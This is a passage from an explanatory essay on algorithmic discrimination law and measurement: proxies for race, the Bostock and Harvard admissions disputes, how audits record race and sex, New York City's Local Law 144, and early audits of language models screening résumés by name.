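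Kathleen Creel and Hellman have argued that an arbitrary decision by a single employer is usually not a serious moral problem, because the applicant can try elsewhere. It becomes one when the same arbitrary rule shuts the same people out of a large part of the labor market without a good reason. Suppose that ten employers each reject a fifth of their qualified applicants for some meaningless reason. If their reasons are unrelated, only about one applicant in ten million will be rejected by all ten (0.2^10). If they all use the same program, one in five will be. Each employer rejects the same number of people either way, and the average applicant receives two rejections. Creel and Hellman suggest adding randomness to such systems so that the same people are not rejected every time.

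Algorithms sort people into groups that antidiscrimination law generally does not protect. Some are easy to describe, such as dog owners or people who play video games. Others consist of people who share a pattern of clicks or electronic signals that has no name. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues that the law should protect both kinds, because people cannot avoid or challenge a classification that they cannot see or understand. She calls this condition artificial immutability, since in practice people can no more change such a trait than an inborn one.

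These cases expose a weakness in the original comparison between earlobes and sex. Unlike sex, earlobes have no social meaning, but hardly anyone makes decisions based on them either. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mention both differences, describing the officer's dislike as an idiosyncrasy that reflects no general pattern. When the software rejects people with attached earlobes everywhere, it creates a pattern without giving earlobes a social meaning, and this already seems like a grave injustice. So part of what makes sex discrimination so serious may be how often it happens to the same people, apart from anything it expresses about them.

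Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could answer that the software is creating the earlobe society they imagined. If people with attached earlobes were poor and unemployed for long enough, others would notice, and stereotypes would follow. But the applicants have a serious complaint before that happens. Others might also never notice, especially if the trait were one of Wachter's nameless patterns. People with the trait would then have a low social position even though others had no shared expectations about them.

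One could also say that the software's rejections are a grave wrong but not discrimination. This fits Hellman's theory, because a rejection based on a pattern nobody can perceive does not demean anyone, which may be why she and Creel object to the exclusion instead. Lippert-Rasmussen could say that the group is not yet salient, though its members suffer great harm. Because the program has no attitudes, Eidelson would have to look for disrespect in the people who built or bought it, who may have been careless about applicants' interests. Moreau could object that whatever trait the program uses to reject people, it denies them access to work, which they need to live as equals.

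## When acting on a related trait counts as acting on the category

Employers and lenders usually keep race out of the data they give their software, but almost everything they leave in is correlated with it. Hu (2024), in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, thinks this raises a puzzle that has had too little attention. The puzzle is whether a program that marks people down for a trait more common among Black people is deciding on the basis of race, or only on the basis of something correlated with race. Treating every such decision as based on race would cover almost all predictions about Americans, but treating none of them that way would let an employer get around the law by deleting one column of data.

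When a program acts on a trait related to race, people often say it uses a proxy for race, but they mean different things by "proxy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes four accounts. A trait might be a proxy because it is strongly correlated with race, because it helps with prediction only through that correlation, because past injustice explains the correlation, or because someone chose it in order to select by race. Courts have not settled on a definition either. Gamal's *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* reports that they have called location and ancestry proxies for race, but not pending criminal charges or certain hairstyles that are heavily associated with race.

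### Sorting the effects of race

A hypothetical lender has customers in two postcodes, North and South. Black borrowers make up 20 percent of its customers in North and 80 percent in South. The table gives the share of each group that fails to repay.

| | White borrowers | Black borrowers | All borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4% | 6% | 4.4% |
| South | 8% | 10% | 9.6% |

Software given only borrowers' postcodes will treat South as 5.2 percentage points riskier than North. The difference between the two places is 4 points for borrowers of the same race. The other 1.2 points arise because a larger share of South's borrowers are Black, and Black borrowers default slightly more often in both places. For that part of the difference, the software is using the postcode as a clue to race.

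Yang, a law professor, proposes statistical methods for removing both the direct effects of race and proxy effects like this one, even when every input is correlated with race. Here the lender could account for race when estimating each postcode's risk, then charge everyone in South for 4 extra points of risk instead of 5.2.

The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz ask instead whether the trait would still be useful after controlling for the protected category. If not, it is a proxy. Suppose the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information, but its software uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership is a proxy because it predicts claims only through members' tendency to have the gene. Under this test, the postcode is not a proxy for race, because most of its predictive power remains after controlling for race. Hellman (2025),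 in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, considers this a weakness of the test, since a postcode that prevents Black borrowers from getting loans seems like a plausible example of a proxy.

Hu argues that approaches which identify the causal effects of race and then distinguish among them fail from the start because they avoid taking a firm position on what race is. In the lender example, suppose people in South default more often because they have less savings, and they have less savings because banks refused to lend there for decades after Black families moved in. Then the remaining 4 points have a racial history too, even though they also affect white residents. An analyst could count everything that race has influenced, but that would include most of what a lender knows about anyone. If she counts only some of it, she needs a reason for her choice, and a causal diagram doesn't provide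 one. Even drawing an arrow from race to postcode assumes that being Black is separate from living in a segregated neighborhood.

Gamal adds that officials have used many of these supposed proxies to decide what race people were. In the 1920s, federal law allowed only white people and people of African birth or descent to become naturalized citizens. An appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant described as a "high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood", born in Punjab, was white. The question mentioned caste, religion, ancestry and birthplace, and the Supreme Court answered no. Gamal therefore finds it paradoxical to treat race as something that a statistician can isolate from its proxies. The history shows that race and these traits developed together. It is weaker evidence that they are inseparable now, since hardly anyone considers their postcode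 when reporting their race.

### Postcodes, names, arrests and shoes

Hu answers the puzzle with a thick constructionist account of race. On this account, having a race means occupying a social position on the basis of certain bodily traits, and a set of statistical regularities indicates what that position is. Some of the correlations that software finds are therefore part of what it is to be Black in the United States. A program that acts on those correlations is acting on race, even if it has no variable for race and nobody intended it to discriminate. Acting on correlations that do not help make up the position is not acting on race.

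For comparison, under a simple causal test, a trait is a proxy if the protected category influences the trait and the trait influences the decision. Hellman considers such a causal connection necessary but not sufficient. Hu's account does not list the constituents of each social position, so the right-hand column below depends on assumptions about what they are.

| Trait | Simple causal test | Constitutive account |
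|---|---|---|
| Postcode | Proxy for race, because discrimination influenced where people live | Acting on race, if segregated housing is part of the position |
| Distinctively Black name | Proxy for race, because parents' race influences the names they choose | Acting on race, if the name counts against someone because of what people associate with being Black |
| Prior arrests | Proxy for race, to the extent that police arrest Black people more readily | Acting on race, if greater exposure to arrest is part of the position |
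| Shoe size | Proxy for sex, because sex influences the size of people's feet | Not acting on sex, because small feet are not part of women's social position |

The two approaches lead to the same conclusions about the first three traits but to different remedies. A causal analyst who thinks that police arrest Black people too readily would try to estimate how many arrests are due to biased policing, discount those and let an employer use the rest. On a constitutive account, using the rest may still count as acting on race. Some of those arrests may result from poverty or from growing up in a heavily policed neighborhood, and these could be part of the social position that Black people occupy.

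Shoe size is a harder case for the constitutive account than it looks. Suppose a company has mostly promoted men, and its software learns from the company's records to prefer applicants with large shoes. The software will reject most women, and most people would say this has something to do with sex. Prince and Schwarcz's test correctly counts it as acting on sex, because shoe size predicts promotion only through its correlation with sex. A constitutive account can reach the same result, but only by looking beyond the trait itself. Women's poorer chances of promotion are plausibly part of their social position, and the software acts on those chances by using shoe size. The constitutive account then depends on why a trait is useful to the software, which is a causal question.

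A more common worry is that the constitutive account is too broad. Income, schooling, credit history and arrests could all be part of what race is, and a bank that ignored all of them could hardly lend to anyone. The account also gives odd results in individual cases. If the lender rejects a white man because he lives in South, it has apparently acted on the basis of race, even though nobody thought he was Black and a Black applicant from North would have got the loan.

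The usual view is that acting on a category is not wrong in itself. In *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman give the example of a company that promotes only people who have never been late or missed a day. Fewer women will qualify, because society expects them to do more caregiving. In that sense sex explains the outcome, but calling the policy discriminatory requires a further principle about which social expectations the law should try to change. They think the law has no reason to forbid discrimination by shoe size or earlobes, because no stereotypes worth disrupting are attached to those traits.

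This is a good moral answer, but it is hard to use in an American court. Under Title VII, business necessity can justify disparate impact but not disparate treatment (intentional discrimination). The statute makes a narrow exception for jobs that require a person of a certain sex, religion or national origin, but none for race. If a court treated every use of arrest records as disparate treatment by race, a school that rejected a bus driver over repeated arrests for drunk driving would have no defense. To adopt Hu's account and avoid this result, courts would have to let employers justify some ways of acting on race.

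Hellman suggests that courts can often avoid the question of what constitutes a category. In her view, calling a trait a proxy, in the sense that matters, means that decisions based on it should face the same scrutiny as decisions based on the protected category. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, the employer should face the same burden of justification whether wheelchair use is part of disability or a proxy for it.

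Hellman decides which traits deserve this treatment by asking whether using the trait means much the same as using the category. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a well-known women's college, expresses much the same thing as rejecting women. She finds postcodes a closer case, because their association with race comes from the well-known history of lenders excluding Black neighborhoods. Courts that took her approach would avoid a dispute about metaphysics, but they would have to agree on what a decision expresses, which may be no easier. They could also miss some of the traits that Hu would count. Using a spending pattern that no human has noticed expresses nothing about Black people, even if the pattern results entirely from their social position.

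### The two comparisons in *Bostock*

The Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which was whether an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender does so "because of" sex, which Title VII forbids. At the hearing, the employees' lawyer Pamela Karlan described a man and a woman who each tell their employer that they married Bill last weekend. The employer fires the man and gives the woman a couple of days off to celebrate.

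Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion used much the same comparison. It imagined two employees who are both attracted to men and are alike in every relevant way, except that one is a man and the other a woman. If the employer fires only the man, he has lost his job because of his sex. Justice Alito replied in dissent that this example leaves out half of the cases:

| Employee | Fired? |
|---|---|
| Man attracted to men | Yes |
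| Woman attracted to men | No |
| Woman attracted to women | Yes |
| Man attracted to women | No |

Alito pointed out that the two people who lose their jobs differ in both their own sex and the sex they are attracted to, and share only a sexual orientation. The majority compares the first row with the second, which changes only the employee's sex, while the dissent compares the first row with the third, which also changes the partner's sex. The Court ruled for the employees by six votes to three.

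The disagreement involves three facts: the employee's sex, the partner's sex, and whether the two are the same. Any two of these determine the third, so changing the employee's sex also changes one of the other two. The instruction to change only the employee's sex is therefore incomplete until someone says which of the other facts should stay the same.

Dembroff and colleagues wrote their essay while the case was pending. They thought the employees should win, but that neither comparison could show why. Imagining the man who married Bill as a woman keeps the marriage the same but changes its social meaning, because people expect women to marry men. Keeping the violation of expectations, as the employers wanted, means also replacing Bill with a woman. Dembroff and colleagues think each side chose the comparison that fits what it already believed about discrimination. They also accuse conservatives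 of inconsistency. In disputes about race, conservatives like to change race alone, which makes affirmative action look discriminatory, but they resist changing sex alone, because that would make separate locker rooms look discriminatory too.

Dembroff and colleagues would replace the test with three questions: what a society expects of men and women, whether those expectations explain the decision, and whether the decision is wrong in the way that Title VII prohibits. Their model case is *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), in which a firm held a woman's aggressive manner and lack of makeup against her. The firm objected to a lack of makeup only in women.

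Discrimination can go undetected if we only ask whether a person would have been treated differently as the other sex. For example, an employer might fire everyone who is emotional and caring at work because he looks down on qualities he considers effeminate. A man he fired would also have been fired if he were a woman, but the employer is still acting on an idea about women.

A defender of the majority's test can say that only the majority's comparison follows the Court's rule of changing one thing at a time. Each person's sex is a fact about that person alone, but sexual orientation, as the employers used the term, is a relation between the employee's sex and Bill's. The majority changes the employee's sex and leaves Bill as he was. To keep sexual orientation the same, the dissent has to change Bill's sex as well.

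The test is still sound even though changing the employee's sex changes the meaning of the marriage. The employer approves of marrying Bill when a woman does it and disapproves when a man does, so the employee lost his job because of his sex. The majority also explained that firing lesbians as well does not excuse the employer, because Title VII protects individuals and not just the balance between groups. An employer who fires a woman for being too masculine and a man for being too feminine has discriminated twice.

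This reply is convincing for *Bostock* itself, because it requires only a bodily notion of sex, which the majority assumed for the sake of argument. The employer who despises effeminate qualities remains a problem for the test, though some would deny that he fires anyone because of that person's own sex. The larger problem is that the test also applies to rules most people accept. A company that disciplines a man for using the women's showers would not have disciplined a woman for using them. The Court declined to say whether such rules are lawful. To defend them, one has to argue that they treat people differently without treating anyone worse, and imagining the employee as the other sex does not help with that argument.

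### Harvard's personal rating

Economists had a similar disagreement in the lawsuit in which Students for Fair Admissions accused Harvard of discriminating against Asian American applicants. Harvard's admissions officers gave each applicant several scores, including a "personal rating" for qualities such as kindness and courage. On average, Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings than white applicants, although their academic ratings were higher.

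The plaintiffs' expert, Peter Arcidiacono, left the personal rating out of his statistical model because he thought race had influenced it. He found that being Asian American reduced an applicant's chances of admission. Harvard's expert, David Card, included the rating and found no statistically significant penalty.

Both results can come from the same data. Suppose a college gives a high personal rating to 30 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Asian American applicants with the same grades. It admits 20 percent of those with a high rating and 5 percent of the rest, whatever their race. It then admits 9.5 percent of the white applicants (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5) and 8 percent of the Asian American applicants (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5). An analyst who ignores the rating finds a penalty of 1.5 percentage points, while one who controls for it finds none.

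Greiner and Rubin's rule about timing favors leaving the rating out of the analysis, because admissions officers assign it after they could have seen the applicant's race. But the rating also summarizes essays and letters of recommendation that the rest of the data doesn't capture. If those differed on average between racial groups, leaving the rating out would make that difference look like bias by Harvard.

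Better evidence could settle some of this. Harvard could have had officers rate the same files with signs of race removed. If the gap disappeared, that would be strong evidence that the officers had caused it. If it remained, people would still disagree about what to conclude. For example, teachers may write less warmly about Asian American students because they see them as diligent but reserved, and an analyst would then have to decide whether Harvard may rely on those letters. A thick constructionist might add that this stereotype is part of what being Asian American is in the United States, so an officer who repeats the teachers' judgment is acting on race. Either way, the choice of controls rests on a moral judgment, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state openly.

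The trial judge considered analyses with and without the rating, and found in 2019 that Harvard had not intentionally discriminated against Asian American applicants. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 without choosing between the economists, because Harvard openly gave weight to race in deciding whom to admit.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact after the dispute

Lawyers commonly distinguish disparate treatment, in which the decision-maker acts on the protected category, from disparate impact, in which the decision-maker acts on something merely correlated with it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view of social categories undermines this distinction. Dembroff and colleagues write in a footnote that if social meanings and relations constitute sex, then someone who acts on one of them is acting on sex, and the two concepts no longer differ in this way. Kohler-Hausmann had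 earlier argued that only a biological view of race could preserve the usual distinction, but a thin constructionist can also preserve it by treating everything beyond looks and ancestry as a correlate.

Another way to draw the line is to ask why the decision-maker acted, which does not require a theory of race or sex. The Supreme Court did this in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans a lifelong preference for civil service jobs at a time when, as Hellman notes, 97.7 percent of veterans were men. The Court held that this was intentional sex discrimination only if the legislature had chosen the policy "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it.

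This distinction is clear, but Hellman points out that if discrimination requires acting on something one takes to be a reason, a machine learning system will almost never discriminate, because it has no reasons. Unless a person told the system to look for proxies, plaintiffs would have to rely on disparate impact, as Mobley did after Judge Lin's 2024 ruling.

This question matters much more now that the federal government has turned against disparate impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it national policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give enforcement low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close the disparate impact complaints it was investigating. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organizations that receive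 its funding, such as police departments. Private individuals had been unable to sue under those rules since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so enforcement had depended on the government.

Employment is different, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and a president cannot repeal a statute. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims, as Mobley has, but now largely without the agency that used to investigate for them, and few rejected applicants can find out how a vendor's software works. Plaintiffs therefore have more reason than before to argue that a program that marks down applicants for their postcode or college treats people differently by race.

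Opponents of diversity programs can use the same argument. In July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi issued guidance to recipients of federal funds, including universities. Hellman quotes its warning that neutral criteria such as "lived experience" or geographic targeting are unlawful if they function as proxies for protected characteristics and the institution intends them to advantage or disadvantage people based on those characteristics. Suppose a college prefers applicants whose parents did not attend college, hoping to admit more Black and Latino students. If having parents without degrees is part of the social position that constitutes being Black, then the college is acting on race and faces the same heavy burden of justification as if it had used race openly. Hu could reply that acting on race to reduce a disadvantage is not wrong, but the Supreme Court applies its strictest test to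 racial classifications regardless of which group they are meant to help.

Hellman defends such preferences, arguing that favoring first-generation students does not carry the same message as favoring a race. The law is unsettled. Her earlier article, *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, finds two conflicting lines of Supreme Court cases. One forbids universities to use race where neutral means of pursuing diversity would be enough, which suggests that they may use those means. The other forbids neutral policies that a government adopts specifically because they will burden one race or sex.

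The same conflict affects employers who want to correct their software. They can seldom find or remove a disparate impact without looking at data on race, and some scholars assume that using this data is disparate treatment. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that it often is not. If an employer discovers that a program penalizes Black applicants for an irrelevant trait and removes that trait for everyone, the employer has considered race in designing the program but has not preferred any applicant because of race.

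## How data and audit rules record race and sex

To check software for racial disparities, an auditor needs data on each applicant's race. That data could come from a box the applicant ticked, an interviewer's impression, a government record, or a guess based on the applicant's name and address. These sources usually agree, but when they don't, an auditor who chooses one leans toward a view of what race is before comparing any applicants. An interviewer's impression is close to Ásta's idea of a status that other people confer, while a checkbox lets applicants decide for themselves what the question means.

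### Four ways of filling in the column

Interviewers decided people's race in the US census until 1960, when it switched to self-identification. When people classify themselves, the form still shapes their answers. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes an open question about racial identity from a form with fixed boxes, because someone may not find their answer there.

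An observer's classification depends on what the observer knows. Someone who sees only a person's face may classify them differently from someone who also hears their accent or reads their surname.

Official records often don't show how people were classified. The data in the COMPAS dispute, the best-known argument about error rates by race, came from a sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people by race. The sociologist Pamela Oliver told them that a person's recorded race can change from one record to another, even within a single jurisdiction.

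Auditors who have no racial data can estimate it. A common method combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname and the racial make-up of an area:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Suppose a man's surname is Jefferson, which by itself gives a 75 percent chance that he is Black and a 19 percent chance that he is white. Suppose also that white Americans are ten times as likely as Black Americans to live in his area. The odds that he is Black rather than white are then 75 × 1 to 19 × 10, so the chance that he is Black falls to about 28 percent (leaving aside other races). The method would probably record him as white because of his neighborhood, though it treats his address only as evidence of which race he would select on a form, not as part of his race.

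Data on sex can also come from a form, an observer, a passport or a first name. All four agree for most people, so switching from one to another will seldom change the averages for men and women much. But the choice can matter a great deal for transgender people. If an interviewer who is biased against women rejects a transgender woman whose passport lists her as male, an auditor who uses passport data will count her rejection among the men's.

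### How the measure changes the result

A study in Brazil got two sets of results from one group of people. *Does It Matter Who Answers the Race Question?* (Telles and Lim, 1998) used a 1995 national survey that recorded both how respondents classified their own race and how interviewers classified it. The study compared incomes after adjusting for differences in education and work.

| | Interviewer's classification | Self-classification |
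|---|---|---|
| White compared with brown | 26% more | 17% more |
| Black compared with brown | 13% less | 12% less |

The income gap between white and brown Brazilians is about 50% larger when interviewers classify people by race than when people classify themselves. Telles and Lim prefer the interviewers' figures for studying discrimination, because discrimination depends on how others see a person. This is a good reason, but the larger gap may not be due entirely to race. Class also affects racial classification in Brazil, so interviewers may have been more likely to classify a prosperous respondent as white. Some of the income gap would then result from how interviewers assigned the racial categories.

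Guessing race from names can distort a result in either direction. For two invented cases, the table gives the selection rate of Black applicants divided by that of white applicants. A ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths test.

| | Ratio by self-identified race | Ratio by race guessed from names |
|---|---|---|
| Software ignores names | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Software penalizes distinctively Black names | 0.83 | 0.67 |

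In the first case, the software selects 45 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants. The two groups are the same size, and the guess of race is wrong for a fifth of each. These mistakes put some applicants in the wrong group, so the rates appear to be 48 and 57 percent, and the software seems to pass the four-fifths test even though it fails.

In the second case, half of the Black applicants have distinctively Black names. The software selects 40 percent of them and 60 percent of all other applicants. The auditor who guesses race from names compares selection rates of 40 and 60 percent, while the one who uses self-identification compares rates of 50 and 60 percent. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* also warns that a poor stand-in for race can make bias look smaller or larger than it is.

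A person's recorded race can also change after the event under study. Hanna and colleagues cite research by Saperstein and Penner suggesting that people who lose a job or go to prison may describe themselves as darker in later surveys, while people whose position improves may describe themselves as lighter. Such changes can violate the assumption in some causal models that nothing else in the model affects the protected attribute. An auditor can avoid much of this problem by recording race before the decision being audited.

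### What fairness researchers did with race

Computer scientists who study fairness have often given these choices little attention. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers that mention race from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness.

| What the papers did | Number |
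|---|---|
| Gave race some formal definition | 36 |
| Named specific racial categories | 24 |
| Named specific categories and gave a reason for them | 9 |
| Named specific categories and explained how they classified multiracial people | 3 |

The 24 papers with specific categories used 14 different sets of them. The most common set, used in 11 papers, was Black and white or close to it. None of the 24 used exactly the same categories as the US census. Of all 60 papers, including those that left the categories abstract, 13 gave a reason for their choice. Some reasons were technical, such as a method that could handle only two groups. One paper had no data on protected categories and substituted the first two-valued variable in the dataset. That may be harmless when testing whether an algorithm runs, but the result provides no information about race.

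These figures describe the field's early years, and Abdu and colleagues note that the conference has since become more self-critical. Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, still judged fairness research "mostly disconnected from scholarship on racism", though without offering a new count.

Hanna and colleagues trace the problem to treating race as a fixed attribute of individuals, recorded in a single variable with a few values. They argue that this makes racial categories look natural and hides the institutions that produced them. They argue that it also makes groups look interchangeable, as if a formula that equalizes error rates could apply equally to any two groups, whatever their histories. They want researchers to collect several measures of race where possible, explain their choice of measures, and study the measurement of race itself.

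Part of this criticism applies more to long-term studies than to audits. An applicant's race might change between two censuses, but it will rarely change between an application and a rejection a week later. The demand for several measures applies even to a single decision, because the Brazilian interviewers and respondents disagreed at the same moment.

*Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) proposes replacing the usual categories in some analyses with race-like groups that an algorithm finds in patterns of segregation. Benthall and Haynes see a paradox in using unequal categories to make systems fair, but they also say that systems that ignore race reproduce existing inequality. Hanna and colleagues share this concern but reject the proposal, because people would still interpret the new groups as races, and because groups built from housing patterns may not suit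 a study of courts or schools.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers to use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law was the first of its kind in the US, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026).

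The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) takes its categories from the EEO-1, a form on which employers report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government. The categories for sex are male and female. Hispanic or Latino people form one category, and all others are classified as white, Black or African American, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Native American or Alaska Native, or of two or more races. The auditor compares the sexes, then the racial and ethnic categories, then every combination of sex and racial or ethnic category.

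The impact ratio is a category's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. These figures come from an invented example in the rule:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

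Women as a whole are selected at almost the same rate as men, but the rate for Native American women is less than four-fifths of the rate for white men. The data include only 17 Native American women, so selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. The auditor could also leave this ratio out, because the rule allows that for any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The published summary would still have to give the category's size and selection rate and explain the omission.

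If the software produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample. An applicant just above the median counts the same as one with the highest score, even if the employer interviews only the top few.

The rule has larger gaps. It does not require the ratio to reach 0.8 or any other level. Local Law 144 would not stop an employer from using the tool in the rule's second example, where Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, though other discrimination laws might. The rule also does not cover age or disability. Mobley is suing Workday on both of those grounds as well as race, and an audit would address only race. The rule applies only to tools whose output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrides conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment, so an employer who gives a recruiter's opinion more weight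 than the score may fall outside it.

The audit requirements also don't specify how to determine which category someone belongs to. In federal instructions for the EEO-1 form, self-identification has long been the preferred method, but employers can use existing records or an observer's judgment if an employee declines to answer. A single column of data can therefore mix results from all three methods. The federal definitions count people with origins in the Middle East or North Africa as white, so an audit that follows them can't detect a disparity between Egyptian and Swedish applicants.

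### Missing answers and pooled results

In the rule's first example, the auditor leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown and reports their number. That is about 9 percent of those assessed, but the rule sets no upper limit, and real datasets can lack this information for far more people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022, which software from the vendor pymetrics had scored on how applicants played online games. Race was missing for about 60 percent of applicants and sex for 52 percent. If applicants who reported their race fared differently from those who did not, disparities measured only among those who reported it could be misleading.

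Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is too high to indicate adverse impact. But Bommasani and colleagues also examined each position separately, as US guidelines do, and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data, after correcting for the number of tests. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact.

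Bana explains in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) that if software favors a group for warehouse jobs and disfavors it for finance jobs, the overall average can look balanced. Local Law 144 lets auditors combine data from several employers, so a published ratio may hide such disparities.

### Enforcement in 2026

The city did little to enforce the law in its first few years. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city agency had found one. The agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's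 *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The agency has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, more staff, and a research division. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* advised companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but it will not by itself make their racial categories finer or their data more complete.

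### Permission to collect the data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of data on racial or ethnic origin, though it does not put sex in the same sensitive class. An auditor in Paris may therefore be able to compare men with women but have no lawful way to compare racial groups.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains an exception that allows providers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring software, to process sensitive data such as race under safeguards. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. The exception does not define racial categories or require applicants to report their race. New York's rule sets the categories and requires a calculation, but leaves the source of the data open.

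Employers can be liable for disparities whether or not they have the data to find them. New Jersey's disparate impact rules, in force since December 15, 2025, make employers responsible for automated tools they buy from vendors, as Boudjalis explains in *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules*. An employer there who never asks applicants about race will struggle to tell whether a purchased tool complies.

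### In defense of coarse categories

Official categories are crude, but they make results comparable. If every vendor defined its own racial categories, as fairness researchers have done, an employer could not tell whether one tool was better than another or whether a tool had improved since last year. Fixed categories also make cheating harder. Abdu and colleagues warn that someone free to choose the categories could pick ones that make the results look equal.

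These categories also have legal force. Courts and agencies already use them, so a disparity between these groups is easier to turn into a complaint than one between groups an algorithm has discovered. People use the categories too, to describe themselves and to organize politically. Hanna and colleagues, despite their criticism, cite a study by Howell and Emerson that compared five ways of measuring race in the United States. A simple five-category measure of self-identified race explained more of the variation in income, housing and health than the others did.

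These are good reasons to keep the official categories as a minimum, but they don't rule out recording more detail. An auditor can record that an applicant is Egyptian and still count them as white in the official table. But finer groups will be smaller, so their ratios will be as unstable as the one for the 17 Native American women.

### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on what the auditor wants to know. Hanna and colleagues recommend observed race for studying discrimination, which makes sense when a person makes the decision. It works less well for software that doesn't use images or recordings of people, because there is no observer's impression for the auditor to match.

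| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software select fewer members of a legally protected group? | Self-identification, in official categories | Many people may not answer |
| Does an interviewer treat people worse because of the race or sex she perceives? | Classification by observers with the same information as the interviewer | Clothes or status may affect the observers too |
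| Does an official who sees only a file treat people differently by recorded race? | The race in that file | It may not match how people identify |
| Does the software respond to names that suggest a race or sex? | The race or sex that people infer from the names | It misses group members with other kinds of names |
| Does face-analysis software work worse on dark skin? | Skin tone | It captures only one aspect of race |

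Comparing the disparity under two measures of race may help an auditor tell whether software responds to names. In the invented cases above, the disparity shrinks under name-based guesses when the software ignores names, and grows when it penalizes distinctively Black names. A larger disparity under name-based guesses is therefore a reason to suspect that the software responds to names, but not proof, because applicants with distinctively Black names may also differ from other Black applicants in their schools or neighborhoods.

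## What an audit of an automated decision system should vary and hold fixed

Auditors can test more directly whether software responds to names by changing the name on an application, running the software again and comparing the results. They do the same with a stated race or sex. This is an audit study with a program in place of the employer, and it costs very little because an auditor can submit one résumé thousands of times.

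### Changing one input

Many systems pass such a test for a trivial reason. Suppose a bank's software adds an applicant's annual salary to five times the balance in their account, and approves a loan if the total exceeds $225,000. Write b(x₁, x₂) for its decision on someone with salary x₁ and balance x₂. An auditor who changes "female" to "male" in the bank's files and leaves the rest alone will always find that

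b(x₁, x₂) − b(x₁, x₂) = 0,

because sex is not one of the inputs. The answer would still be zero if the bank had picked the formula in order to turn women away.

The zero shows that the software ignores the entry for sex, but the bank could have established that by listing the inputs. To learn more, the auditor has to change something the software reads, and then has to decide which other facts should change along with a person's sex.

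### Language models that read résumés

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, read a résumé as text, so a different name can change their decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) had 14 models act as hiring managers for about 6,000 real US job postings and gave each model 24,024 pairs of invented applicants. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used about 110 real résumés from IT workers. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five newer models. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) removed names and gave nine smaller models 620 invented résumés for jobs in Sydney.

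| Audit | What changed | What stayed the same | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | First and last name | Education, past jobs, age, sex and the job posting | One model from 2023 advanced white names 2.1 points more often. Later models showed no clear gap or favored Black names by up to 3.0 points. |
| Karvonen and Marks | Name or, in a separate test, college affiliation | The rest of the résumé and the description of the employer | Gaps of about 2 points or less without details of the employer, and up to 12 points in favor of Black and female candidates with them |
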